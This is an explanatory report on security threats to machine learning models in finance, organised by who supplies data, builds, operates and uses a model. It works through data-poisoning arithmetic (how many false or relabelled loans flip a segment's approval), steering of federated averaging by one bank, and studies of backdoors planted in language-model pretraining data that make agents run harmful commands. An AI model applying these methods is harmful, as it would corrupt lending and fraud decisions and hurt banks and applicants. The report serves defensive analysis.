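# Security threats across roles in the development and operation of machine learning models in finance

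## Who are the parties to a machine learning model used in finance?

Banks, insurers and payment companies use machine learning models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, flag suspicious payments and answer customers' questions. A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose settings a computer works out from examples, whereas conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Often one organisation supplies the examples, another builds the model, a third runs it, and others use the results. What each can damage or notice depends on its role, so a security analysis has to begin by establishing who does what.

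For example, a bank that lends to households might commission an outside firm to build a loan classifier, a model that separates applicants who will probably repay from those who will probably default.

### From past loans to a decision

The firm begins with records of old loans. Each record contains an input, which is what the bank knew about the applicant at the time (income, existing debts, years in the same job), and a label, which is whether the applicant later repaid or defaulted. Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning. *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how to govern machine learning, describes it as a search for a function that maps inputs to labels. The function contains adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In a very simple loan model, one weight might set how much an extra thousand euros of debt adds to the estimated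 risk.

To adjust the weights, the builder needs a measure of error, the loss. For classification a common choice is cross-entropy, which for a single record comes down to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what really happened. Suppose the model gave an old applicant a 90 percent chance of repaying. If she repaid, the loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.11. If she defaulted, it is −ln 0.1, about 2.30. Training then repeats one small step many times, each time on a randomly drawn batch of records:

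$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *w* stands for the weights, *L* for the loss on the batch and η for a step size that the builder chooses. Each step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The formula includes no check on whether a record is true, so a false label also moves the weights, and usually further than a true one because the model's error on it is larger.

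Before delivery, the builder measures the model's performance on records kept out of training. The bank then uses the model on new applications. The model takes an applicant's details and returns a score, such as a 7 percent chance of default. The bank applies a separate rule to turn that score into a decision. For example, it might approve applicants below 5 percent and send those between 5 and 10 percent to a loan officer. An applicant at 5.2 percent therefore has a reason to want a slightly lower score.

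### Four roles, and why "the bank" is not one of them

A machine learning model used in finance involves four roles. The **training data provider** supplies the records the model learns from; it may be a credit bureau, a data vendor or another bank. The **model builder** chooses the method, trains the model and delivers it. The **model operator** runs the finished model and returns its outputs. The **system user** submits an input to the running model and receives the output. At each handover of data, a model, an input or an output between roles, the recipient has to rely on work they did not observe.

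The list doesn't include "the bank" because a bank is an organisation, and an organisation may hold one or more of the roles. In the loan example, the bank is a training data provider because it supplies data on its own past loans, and a credit bureau may add more. The outside firm is the model builder. If the bank installs the classifier on its own computers, it is also the operator and the user. If it sends each application to the firm's servers, the firm becomes the operator, though the bank's loan officer may still see the same score on the same screen.

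In other arrangements, the bank supplies data and another party builds the model. Cloud companies offer machine learning as a service, in which a customer uploads data and the platform both trains the model and answers queries. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) treats such a service as a black box, because the platform conceals the model and the training algorithm from the people who own the data. A bank that buys this service provides the training data and uses the model, but cannot see the model or how it was trained. In Japan, the financial regulator has been the model builder and regional banks the data providers. The Financial Services Agency (2025) trained a model on the banks' corporate loan details and macroeconomic indicators, meant to catch early signs of change in the condition of domestic industries.

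A single supplier can also play two roles that deserve different degrees of trust. *Private Training Set Inspection in MLaaS* (2023), which proposes a way for customers to check what data a purchased model was trained on, splits the seller into a data provider and a model training vendor. It assumes that the vendor honestly follows the agreed procedure and that the data provider may lie about having the data the customer asked for. This assumption makes the technical problem manageable, but a bank that knows its supplier only through a contract has no particular reason to make it.

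Researchers have divided up the parties in other ways, and their terms are inconsistent. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) identified six roles by asking who needs an explanation of a model's output. Their "operator" enters the query and would be called the user elsewhere. The table compares the terms.

| Role | Holder in the loan example | Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Tomsett and colleagues |
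|---|---|---|---|
| Training data provider | The bank, a credit bureau | Data collector | No separate role |
| Model builder | The outside firm | Model builder | Creator |
| Model operator | The bank or the outside firm | Model owner or model builder | Creator, for deployment and maintenance |
| System user | The bank's lending staff | End user | Operator |
| Assessed party | The loan applicant | End user | Decision-subject |

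Chandrasekaran and colleagues use "model owner" for the party that has the task to be solved, sets the requirements and specifies who may have access. In the loan example, that is the bank, even if the firm both builds and runs the classifier. Tomsett and colleagues, who also use a loan application as an example, distinguish the lender's customer-facing employees, who work with the system, from the senior employees who decided how its outputs turn into decisions. A bank can therefore be the system user while the employee working with the system has no say over the threshold.

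### The user and the person being judged

The vocabularies differ most in the last row of the table. For Chandrasekaran and colleagues, an end user may be a company's customer, a hospital patient or a citizen asking for government benefits. Many such people never use the system themselves, and someone else enters their details and reads the result. For security purposes they need a separate term, the **assessed party**, which means the person or firm the output is about, who may shape the input without using the system.

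Masashi Une, a researcher at the Bank of Japan, presented the lending case in an October 2018 talk giving his personal views, *金融分野におけるセキュリティ* ("Security in the financial sector") (Une, 2018). In his slides, a financial institution sends data to an outside provider of machine learning analysis, which returns a score from a model trained on information about past lending. The customer asks for the loan, and the institution considers the score when deciding whether to lend. The institution is the system user. The applicant is the assessed party, and she controls what she declares on the form, which documents she attaches, and when she applies. Tomsett and colleagues noted that a lender may fear an applicant who understands the model well enough to game it.

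Une's next diagram, on fraud detection, includes the fraudster as a party, alongside the person making the transaction, the operator of the detection system and the financial institution. The roles are the same as in lending, but the assessed party is in a much stronger position. A loan applicant gives her name, waits for an answer and, if approved, owes the bank money for years. Someone paying with a stolen card creates the model's input by choosing the amount, shop and time of the transaction. He can roughly infer the model's output from whether the payment goes through, and he can try again with another card. The output may also affect the wrong person, since the bank will block the account of a cardholder who had nothing to do with the payment.

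### What an attack can damage

Security specialists commonly classify attacks by what they compromise: the correctness of outputs (integrity), the secrecy of data or of the model (confidentiality), or the availability of the service. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses these categories for predictive models but calls confidentiality "privacy".

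Four kinds of attack aim mainly at correctness.

- **Data poisoning** means adding or altering training records so that the model learns something an attacker wants. Invented loans, all repaid on time, could teach the classifier to trust a certain kind of applicant.
- A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a secret pattern, called the trigger. On every other application the classifier performs as its builder promised.
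- **Evasion** leaves the model alone and alters the input, so that a finished model misjudges it. The change may be too small for a person to notice or to care about.
- **Prompt injection** affects language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. The attacker places text in material that the model reads, such as an uploaded payslip, and the model treats it as an instruction. The result may be a wrong answer or a disclosed secret, so this attack belongs under more than one heading.

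Secrecy is the target of two more.

- **Membership inference** means working out from a model's answers whether a given record was in its training data. For a loan classifier, a positive result can reveal that a certain person once borrowed from a certain bank. The victim is a past borrower, who holds none of the roles and may not know that the model exists.
- **Model extraction** means reconstructing a model from the answers it gives. The attacker obtains something the bank or the firm paid for, and can also rehearse evasion on the copy in private. Stealing the model file by breaking into a network device is a different matter. AISI Japan's *AIシステムに対する既知の攻撃と影響* (2026), an overview of known attacks by that country's AI Safety Institute, leaves such intrusions out and takes the usual defences against them for granted.

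Fewer papers study attacks on availability. In an energy-latency attack, an attacker sends inputs that make the operator's system use unusual amounts of computing, which slows the service for others. Poisoning can also reduce availability if the bad records make the model too unreliable for anyone to use.

Poisoning therefore appears under two headings, a known drawback of sorting attacks by damage. In *Securing AI Systems*, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) criticise NIST's catalogue for listing one attack, model poisoning (tampering with a model's parameters directly), under three identifiers. They sort eleven attack types by technique and then note what each can damage. Sorting by technique suits an engineer choosing defences, but a bank in the middle of an incident is more likely to know the damage first and may never establish the technique.

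An attacker's options also depend on access to the model. **Black-box access** covers only the model's inputs and outputs, while **white-box access** extends to its internal parameters. The builder has white-box access, and an operator who holds the model file can have it too. A system user who connects to the model remotely has black-box access. A loan applicant often has less, since she learns only the decision and not the score. Vassilev and colleagues describe a range of "gray-box" attackers in between. They single out finance as a field where it matters whether an attacker knows the features, which are the quantities the builder computes from raw records before training. Someone who knows that the classifier uses the ratio of debt to income, rather than debt alone, can try to change that ratio.

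### Sorting by party and sorting by failure

Une's talk was part of a line of work at the Bank of Japan's Institute for Monetary and Economic Studies that started from the parties. In February 2019, he and his colleague Shiori Inoue presented a short conference paper, *機械学習システムの構成に基づくセキュリティ分析*, which analysed the threats to each possible configuration of a machine learning system. A fuller paper, *Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems for the Financial Sector* (Inoue and Une, 2019), followed the same year. It sorted systems into twelve types by the relationships among the entities involved, and covered the vulnerabilities, threats and countermeasures for each type before turning to typical uses in finance. A journal version, Inoue and Une (2020), kept the twelve types.

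Kan (2021), a colleague at the same institute, soon took a different approach. *Security Risks of Machine Learning Systems and Taxonomy* classifies the ways a model can fail by whether an attacker intended the failure, where the vulnerability lies, and which functional characteristic is lost. An earlier taxonomy by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Center, reported by Boing Boing (2019), also divided failures into intentional and unintended ones.

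If defaults among newly approved borrowers suddenly doubled, Kan's scheme would have a place for every explanation, including a recession that had made the old loan records a poor guide without any attack. An analysis of who could attack whom can easily miss that case. But none of Kan's three axes identifies a party. A bank could classify the problem on all three (deliberate, located in the training data, correctness lost) and still not know whether to contact the credit bureau, the outside firm or its own data department. Determining responsibility also requires knowing how the roles are arranged, which Inoue and Une put first.

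Kan wrote in 2021 that the field had no agreed taxonomy. It still had several in 2025, when Kiribuchi and colleagues published tables matching their own list to NIST's and to that of MITRE, an American research organisation. Both tables had gaps. Taxonomies also differ in how they treat the attacker, which matters to a bank that buys its models. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list the adversary as a separate principal, alongside the owner, the builder and others, though they allow that one entity may hold several of these positions. Kawamoto, in *A Taxonomy of Security Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of AI Systems*, starts from the observation that stakeholders themselves can be attackers. A bank that pictures the attacker only as an outsider will tend to accept the selling firm's own test results as evidence that the classifier is sound. If the firm or one of its employees might be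 the attacker, the bank needs a check that the firm did not carry out.

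## How does the division of roles change who can attack whom?

A bank can check a supplied model itself only if it has, for example, the loan records, the model file or permission to submit test applications. Whether it has these depends on which of the four roles it kept. The division of roles also determines how much a dishonest supplier, or someone who has broken into that supplier, can access.

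### Fifteen ways to divide four roles

If exactly one organisation holds each role, there are 15 ways to divide the four roles. One organisation can hold all four (1 way). Two organisations can split them three and one (4 ways) or two and two (3 ways). With three organisations, one holds two roles and the others hold one each (6 ways). Four organisations can hold one role each (1 way).

A quicker method is to follow the chain from data provider to builder to operator to user and mark each of the three handovers as internal or external, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible results. These marks are enough to identify the arrangement when every organisation holds only adjacent roles. In the other seven arrangements, an organisation holds two roles with someone else's role in between, and the marks don't show that the same organisation holds both.

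The loan example is one of those seven if the bank runs the classifier itself, because the firm's work then comes between the bank's own roles. The three handovers are marked external, external, internal, and the marks would be the same if a data vendor had supplied the records and the bank had received only the finished model. But a bank that supplied the records knows what they contain and can keep some back to test the delivered classifier, while a bank that received only the model has never seen them. The marks are least informative when all three handovers are external, because five different arrangements fit that description.

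The total of 15 depends on starting with these four roles, so the list need not match Inoue and Une's twelve types item by item. Assuming one holder per role is also a simplification, because a credit bureau and a bank may both supply data, and two builders may work on a language model one after the other.

### Five arrangements in use

A bank that builds and runs its own model usually still depends on outside parties. The University of Tokyo's *Loan Examination AI* (2022) describes a "Bank A" where one department develops the loan model, the IT and loan departments run it, and the loan department can overturn its decisions. The model also relies on credit data from an outside party. Applicants enter their own details and see the results on a web page, so they are users of the system as well as the people it assesses.

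When a bank keeps the model file away from outside suppliers, the most likely attacker with white-box access is an employee. The bank will catch that employee only if someone in another department has separate access to the records and the model. Otherwise, a developer who changed the labels on certain old loans could also be the person who reports that the data is clean.

In-house lending models are practical because lenders have many past records of their own to train them on. The Financial Services Agency's *AI ディスカッションペーパー（第 1.1 版）* (2026), a discussion paper on AI in Japanese finance, draws on interviews and a late 2024 survey of 130 firms. Some lenders had trained credit models on their customers' repayment histories. Many firms rated such models as fairly accurate even without human judgment, and the agency attributed this to there being more past records for lending than for fraud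 detection.

If the bank sends its records to an outside firm and gets a finished model back, each side can harm the other. The firm can leak the borrowers' records or hide a backdoor in the model. The bank can copy the firm's work or pass it to a competitor. However, the firm loses access to the model on delivery, and Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues (2023) point out in *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* that a backdoor attack requires malicious action during both development and operation. A dishonest firm would therefore need an accomplice, such as a loan applicant who knows the trigger and puts it on the form.

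A vendor that hosts the model, like the scoring provider in Une's lending diagram, could return a false score for anyone it chose without having to hide anything in the model. It also sees every application, including those from people the bank turns down.

The bank has few ways to detect cheating by the vendor. It can wait for defaults, which may take a year or more, or it can resubmit a fixed set of test applications every month and compare the scores. This test is inconclusive because an ordinary update may change the scores, and a vendor that recognised the test applications could score them correctly while cheating on others. Clients can also attack the vendor, since any of them could attempt model extraction. If the vendor trained the model on pooled records from many lenders, one client could also try membership inference against another's borrowers.

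Language models have made a fourth arrangement common, in which a supplier trains a base model and the bank adapts it. About half of the firms in the Japanese survey used a general-purpose model unmodified. Many others were combining a vendor's model with their own data, or considering it, either by fine-tuning (continuing the training on a smaller set of records) or by having the system look up internal documents before answering. The Financial Services Agency mentions one institution that fine-tuned a model on past customer conversations and fraudulent claims to improve its enquiry chatbot.

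The chatbot's model now has two builders and two sets of training data, so a bad answer could originate with either builder. The bank can narrow down the source by putting the same questions to the model before and after adaptation. Who operates the model also varies. Some Japanese firms run an openly available model on their own servers, while others reach a vendor's model over a private line. The private line protects customers' questions only from outsiders, and the vendor may still be able to see them.

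Joint training by several banks addresses a shortage of data. In anti-money-laundering work, at least one firm told the agency that it had too few records of its own for adequate accuracy and had not put its model into use. Several firms in the same line of business were developing a model together, and others offered or were preparing services that draw on data from many institutions. Pooling gives each bank a model trained on more data, but it also exposes every member to bad records from any one of them. Even an outsider, such as a money launderer with accounts at the least careful member, could influence the model that the other members rely on.

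The table compares the five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who holds each role | What crosses each handover | Who could attack there | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in-house | Bank: all four, often with outside credit data and applicants entering inputs | Records, model and scores pass between departments | Bank staff; the credit bureau; applicants | A department that did not do the work |
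| Training outsourced, model returned | Bank: data, operation, use. Firm: building | Loan records go out; the model file comes back; inputs and scores stay inside | Firm: backdoor, leaked records. Bank: copying the model | Bank, by testing on records it kept back; a leak may go unnoticed |
| Vendor's hosted score | Vendor: building, operation, usually data. Bank: use, sometimes data | Past loans may go out; the model stays with the vendor; applications go out and scores come back | Vendor: false scores, misuse of applications. Clients: extraction, membership inference | Vendor, from unusual queries; bank, from test cases and later defaults |
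| Base model adapted by the bank | Supplier: first data and building. Bank: further data, further building, use. Either: operation | Base model, or access to it, comes in; the bank's records, questions and answers may go out | Supplier: poisoned or backdoored base. Bank staff: bad adaptation data. Users: prompt injection | Bank, by comparing the model before and after adaptation; whoever operates it, from the queries |
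| Several banks training jointly | Banks: data and use. A joint company, vendor or lead bank: building. Either side: operation | Each bank's records go to the builder; a common model or score comes back | Any member or its customers: poisoning. Members: inference about other banks' customers. Builder: as in outsourced training | Builder, by comparing the banks' contributions; each bank, for its own customers only |

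### When using a model also trains it

Some operators keep retraining a model on the inputs it receives. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* assumes this continuous learning in its general diagram of an AI system. With continuous learning, the system user is also a training data provider, usually without a contract that says so.

In Une's diagram of fraud detection, the model learns from existing transactions. If nobody disputes a card payment, the bank may later label it as legitimate and include it in the next round of training. The next version of the model will treat similar payments as slightly more normal. A criminal who controls both a card and a shop can therefore poison the model by using the card at the shop, because he can make sure that nobody disputes the payments.

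The attacker doesn't need many payments if he chooses an unusual kind. Suppose the bank retrains on ten million payments a month and he contributes 1,000 of them. That is 0.01 percent of the total, too little to show up in an overall check. But if they all go to a type of shop that received only 4,000 genuine payments, they make up 20 percent of the training data for that type. Whether that is enough depends on the model and on how different the later fraud looks.

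*Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*, SoS-VO's summary of a risk analysis by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, lists "subtle nudges to an online learning system" among the data risks. An online learning system continues to adjust during use. A bank can slow such nudges by waiting some weeks before accepting a payment as training data, but the model then also takes longer to learn new kinds of fraud.

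Dividing the roles makes it harder to detect payments meant to nudge the model. The operator knows which accounts sent the payments and can notice that 1,000 payments came from a small group of cards. The builder knows how the model changed after retraining. If the bank operates the model but an outside firm retrains it on records without names or account numbers, neither has both pieces of information. To detect the attack, the firm would have to tell the bank that the model had become more lenient towards one type of shop, and the bank would have to look up who had been shopping there.

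Loan applicants have much less influence of this kind. A loan becomes a useful training record only after the borrower has had time to repay or default, and an applicant whom the bank rejects leaves no repayment record. The bank's own staff can influence training data more easily. The Financial Services Agency describes models that firms trained on past screening decisions to help decide whether to guarantee a loan. The label in this data is an employee's decision rather than a borrower's behaviour. An employee who regularly approves weak applications from friends of a certain broker therefore trains the next model to do the same, perhaps unintentionally.

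### When many banks use the same model

When a vendor sells the same model to many banks, an attack that works at one of them may work at the others. Suppose an applicant discovers that a certain way of describing her employment lowers her estimated default risk from 5.2 to 4.8 percent. At a bank that approves applicants below 5 percent, she gets the loan. The same wording should produce the same score at every other bank that uses that version of the model and gives it the same information, but it won't help her at a bank with a threshold of 4 percent. Differences in thresholds, input data and model versions therefore give banks some protection, although banks probably didn't introduce them for that purpose.

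An attacker can also spread trial applications across several banks. If he needs 1,000 to learn how the model behaves, he can send 25 to each of 40 banks, and no single bank will see anything unusual. A vendor that hosts the model for all 40 receives all 1,000 and could notice the pattern, although hosting also gives the vendor the most power to cheat. If the vendor instead gives each bank a copy of the model, nobody sees more than 25 of the trial applications unless the banks share their records of suspicious applications.

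Banks have good reasons to buy from a common supplier, which can correct a weakness for every client at once and may have more security specialists than a small bank. But failures that would have happened at different banks on different days can now happen together.

### How common outside models are

The latest UK figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. The law firm Lewis Silkin writes in its summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), that third parties supplied 39 percent of the AI systems that firms reported and 53 percent of those that firms rated as having high materiality, meaning a large effect on the business.

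Third parties' shares of all AI uses and of high-materiality uses have both risen. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the previous survey, found that a third of AI use cases were third-party implementations, up from 17 percent in 2022. Firms rated 16 percent of their third-party uses as high-materiality, the same proportion as for all uses, which implies that third parties supplied about a third of the high-materiality uses. By 2026 that share had risen to more than half.

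The size of the increase is uncertain because both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded in 2026, 105 completed the full survey, and most of the detailed results come from them. Ten large firms accounted for 62 percent of all the high-materiality systems. The 53 percent figure therefore depends heavily on what those ten buy, and a small lender could be in a very different position.

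Lewis Silkin reports that the three largest providers of model APIs, which let a firm's software send requests to a model on the provider's servers, accounted for 54 percent of the model API relationships that firms reported. For cloud and computing services, the top three accounted for 79 percent. The nearest equivalent figures in 2024 were 44 percent for models and 73 percent for cloud. These figures measure how often firms name the same suppliers. Two banks that name the same supplier may use different models, or different versions of one, so a weakness in one bank's model may not exist in the other's. The figures show that the conditions for a shared failure are common in UK finance, but not how many banks would fail together.

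In October 2026 the FCA said it expects firms to keep fallback options and understand how concentrated their suppliers are, including any reliance on a single model, as The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested an exit plan. A bank that learns of a weakness in its supplier's model may have to choose between continuing to use the model and stopping the service that depends on it.

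## What can go wrong when training data comes from outside?

If a model's fault comes from its training data, switching to another model supplier won't fix it, because the new supplier would train on the same records. In the loan example, neither the bank nor the outside firm saw the credit bureau collect its records, so both have to trust the bureau about what the records contain.

### False records, false labels and tampering in transit

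A lender that reports to the bureau, or a broker with a supply of sham borrowers, could poison a loan model by inventing loans. A clerk with access to the bureau's database could instead change the labels on real loans, so that a borrower who defaulted appears to have repaid. An intruder could also alter the file on its way from the bureau to the firm, leaving the bureau's own copy correct.

A checksum, a short code computed from the contents of a file, exposes tampering in transit if the bureau sends it by a separate route. It does not detect invented loans or false labels, because the bureau would compute the code from a file that was already wrong.

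Data can be poisoned even if every label is confirmed to be correct. *GShield* (2025), a paper on defending joint training, describes clean-label attacks, in which the attacker changes something other than the labels because the labels are checked. Suppose the bank confirms that certain loans were repaid. An attacker could change the borrowers' recorded occupation to that of the people he wants approved, and the label on each loan would still be correct.

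Attackers also differ in how much of the model they want to spoil. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) tests both indiscriminate attacks, which lower overall accuracy, and subpopulation attacks, which target one group of cases. Jagielski, Hand and Oprea presented subpopulation attacks at a 2019 workshop on AI in financial services, according to the references in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023). A dishonest broker has good reason to prefer a subpopulation attack, because he gains nothing if the bank misjudges everyone, and a general fall in accuracy would prompt an investigation.

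### A worked example with one segment

Suppose the bank sorts loans into segments, such as self-employed borrowers under 30 in one region, and estimates an applicant's risk as the past default rate in her segment. It refuses anyone whose estimated risk is 10 percent or more. One segment had 40 defaults on 200 past loans, or 20 percent, so the bank refuses everyone in it. The full data set has 5,000 defaults on 100,000 loans.

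A broker with clients in that segment needs to bring the rate below 10 percent. These are the smallest changes that achieve it.

| Change to the data | Records affected | Segment afterwards | All loans afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40/200 = 20% | 5.00% |
| Add false repaid loans | 201 | 40/401 = 9.98% | 4.99% |
| Relabel defaults as repaid | 21 | 19/200 = 9.5% | 4.98% |
| Leave out defaults | 23 | 17/177 = 9.6% | 4.98% |

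A check on the overall default rate would miss all of them. Leaving out defaults falls outside the usual definition of poisoning. The remaining records are all true, so an auditor who traced each one back to a real loan would find nothing wrong.

If a segment has *N* loans and *D* defaults, and the bank refuses at a rate of *t*, the number of false loans *n* must satisfy

$$n > \frac{D}{t} - N$$

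Here that is 40/0.1 − 200 = 200, so 201 are enough. The formula doesn't include the size of the whole dataset, so with ten million loans the broker would still need 201, and the overall rate would hardly change.

To keep working, the attack needs more false loans than the minimum that gets the bank to start lending to the segment. Once the bank lends there, it sees true outcomes. If it makes 100 loans and 20 default, retraining raises the estimated default rate to 60/501, or 12 percent, and the bank starts refusing again. But it learns of the problem only after making 100 loans that it should have refused under its own rule. The broker would have needed 301 false loans to keep the bank lending after that retraining.

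Few lenders use a model this simple, but the same thing happens in naive Bayes, a classifier that counts how often each characteristic occurs with each label. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) proves that adding a record to the training data of such a model raises the score of that record's label for similar cases and lowers the score of the opposite label. In a model such as logistic regression, a weight affects many segments, so the number of false records needed can't be calculated from one segment's totals.

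### Experiments on fraud and credit data

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) report the most detailed test on bank data. They used about 470,000 real transfers from an Italian bank, added artificial frauds, and trained six fraud detectors. A simulated attacker had taken over 30 customers' accounts and could see their past payments. The attacker trained a separate detector on older transfers and used it to pick frauds that would probably pass. Each fraud the bank's detector accepted entered the next round of training as a legitimate payment, and the attacker then tried larger amounts.

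Over eight weeks, an attacker who knew nothing about the detector's design stole between about €42,000 and €350,000, depending on the detector and how quickly he raised the amounts. His accepted frauds made up only about 0.01 to 0.02 percent of all transactions. In every such setting, the bank caught a fraud against more than half of the victims, though often after money had been stolen. He never stole more than about €65,000 when the detector was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and he stole the most when it was a simpler linear model. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector stole up to €1.03 million and was never caught.

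These sums reflect more than poisoning. The first frauds passed before any retraining, and some of the later ones would probably have passed without it. The detectors also compare each payment with the customer's recent history, so an accepted fraud makes the next one look more normal even if nobody retrains the model.

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), by contrast, argues that fraudsters usually can't see the training set, and that even many of them working in parallel would struggle to inject enough transactions to matter, given how many a live system processes every day. This is a good argument against the threat of an attacker shifting the whole model, but it is weaker against the attack that Paladini and colleagues simulated, which only had to work on 30 customers. However, their attacker had a large set of real bank transfers, which they concede is difficult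 to obtain.

Label changes can have large effects as well. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI in finance, reports an experiment in which Kure and colleagues flipped 5 percent of the labels in insurance-fraud data. Recall, the share of frauds that the model catches, fell from 88 to 47 percent. Flipping 5 percent of the labels can affect a much larger share of the frauds. If one claim in 20 is fraudulent and the attacker swaps labels between equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, changing 5 percent of the records mislabels half of the frauds.

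In another experiment in the survey, Gallagher and colleagues chose which buy and sell labels to flip based on how profitable each trade would have been. Flipping 10 percent of the labels raised a trading model's losses by more than 130 percent. The survey also describes slow poisoning by Zhan and colleagues, who added a few bad records at each round of retraining. The error rate was 0.73 percent after ten rounds and 30 percent after fifteen. They used artificial data with only two features, so the timing is weak evidence of what would happen at a real bank, but a bank that watched only the error rate could get very little warning.

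Poisoning can also harm applicants whom the bank refuses. Some lenders tell them the smallest change that would have led to approval, such as having less debt. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) poisoned a credit dataset and measured the size of these suggested changes. The median size rose in 11 of 12 combinations of model and explanation method, with 10 to 40 percent of the data poisoned. An applicant who followed the advice could therefore change more than she needed to.

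A data provider can plant a backdoor in a model by adding records that pair a trigger with the label the provider wants. *CatBack* (2025) did this with tabular data, the form that loan records take. Its trigger worked more than 80 percent of the time in most tests on one dataset, and results were similar on others, including a credit card dataset. Ordinary accuracy tests are poorly suited to finding such backdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared flipped labels with triggers on two standard sets of small images. Flipped labels reduced accuracy on clean test data, especially for simple linear models, while triggers left most of the normal performance intact.

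### Does a larger dataset dilute the poison?

A language model's training data comes largely from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of that data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

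The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which matters more directly to a bank that adapts a model with its own records. The number of poisoned examples the attack needed changed little when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

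But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't show that their backdoors would survive the further training that commercial models go through. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both limitations in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data, the general text used in the first stage of training, and then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger, either a rare string of characters or an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, was meant to make the agent run a harmful command.

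With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the file path worked on 92.7 percent of prompts for a model with 4 billion parameters and 13.1 percent for one with 0.6 billion. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The rare string worked on only 10.5 percent of prompts, even for the larger model. With the poison reduced to 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4 percent of prompts in a single training run.

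The later clean training didn't remove the backdoor, but the 2,500 documents in this study achieved much less than the 250 in the earlier one. The 2,500 documents were much shorter, so the total amounts of text were close, at about 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) compared with 420,000 in the earlier study. The number of documents needed evidently depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. Neither study tested a model on a bank's own tasks.

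Diluting poisoned data helps protect a model's overall quality, but it offers much less protection against a narrow attack such as the broker's. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicted clean text as the poisoned share of its training data, ε, grew. The loss in quality was roughly proportional to ε raised to a power that changed with the model's size and the length of training.

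### When several banks train one model

Banks that want to train a model together without pooling their records can use federated learning. A coordinator sends each bank the current model. Each bank trains it on its own loans and returns an update, which is the change this made to the weights. The coordinator averages the updates and applies the result. With *K* banks of equal size and an update *u* from each, one round is

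$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k$$

When banks train a shared model by plain averaging, with no limits on the updates they send, one participant that can guess the others' updates can choose the result. For example, suppose nine of ten banks honestly send an increase of 0.02 for a single weight. If the tenth bank wants the weight to fall by 0.10, it can send −1.18, because (9 × 0.02 − 1.18)/10 = −0.10.

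The coordinator can limit this by cutting every update to a fixed range. If the range is −0.05 to 0.05, the tenth bank can do no worse than send −0.05, and the weight still rises by 0.013 instead of 0.02. Taking the median, or middle value, of the updates reduces the tenth bank's influence further. In this example the median is 0.02, so the tenth bank has no influence, although it would have a little if the honest updates differed.

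Both methods reduce the influence of a bank whose borrowers really do differ from the others'. Suppose only one of the ten banks lends to farmers, and its records support an increase of 0.08 in a weight that matters mainly for farm loans, while the others send zero. The average would move the weight by 0.008, the limited average by 0.005 and the median not at all. The other banks may have wanted to train with the farm lender because it had records that they lacked, but its update looks much like an attack to the coordinator.

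An attacker can also stay within the limit and shift the model gradually. A shift of 0.007 per round adds up to 0.35 over 50 rounds if the honest banks' updates don't counteract it. *When AI Meets Wall Street* lists attacks that push the model in a consistent direction each round or imitate the statistics of honest updates, and names credit risk and fraud detection models among the possible targets. It presents these as vulnerabilities and doesn't report losses at real banks.

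If the coordinator weights each bank's update by its number of loans, a bank can gain influence by overstating that number. Among ten banks with 10,000 loans each, one that claimed 90,000 would have half of the total weight. The banks may also encrypt their updates to protect their customers, so that the coordinator learns only the sum, but then it can't easily compare one update with another.

### What the builder can do with the records

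The data provider is at risk too. When the bank sends its loan records to the outside firm, it gives up control over the copy. The firm might keep the records after the contract ends, use them to improve a model for a competing lender, or lose them to an intruder. The bank can't detect any of this by checking its own files, because they stay the same in each case.

Kawamoto and colleagues distinguish the ordinary theft of a dataset from leakage through the model trained on it, and treat only the latter as specific to machine learning. A bank has to deal with both, and the remedies differ. Access controls and deletion apply to the files but don't affect what a model has already learned, so a firm could truthfully certify that it had deleted every loan record while still selling a model trained on those records.

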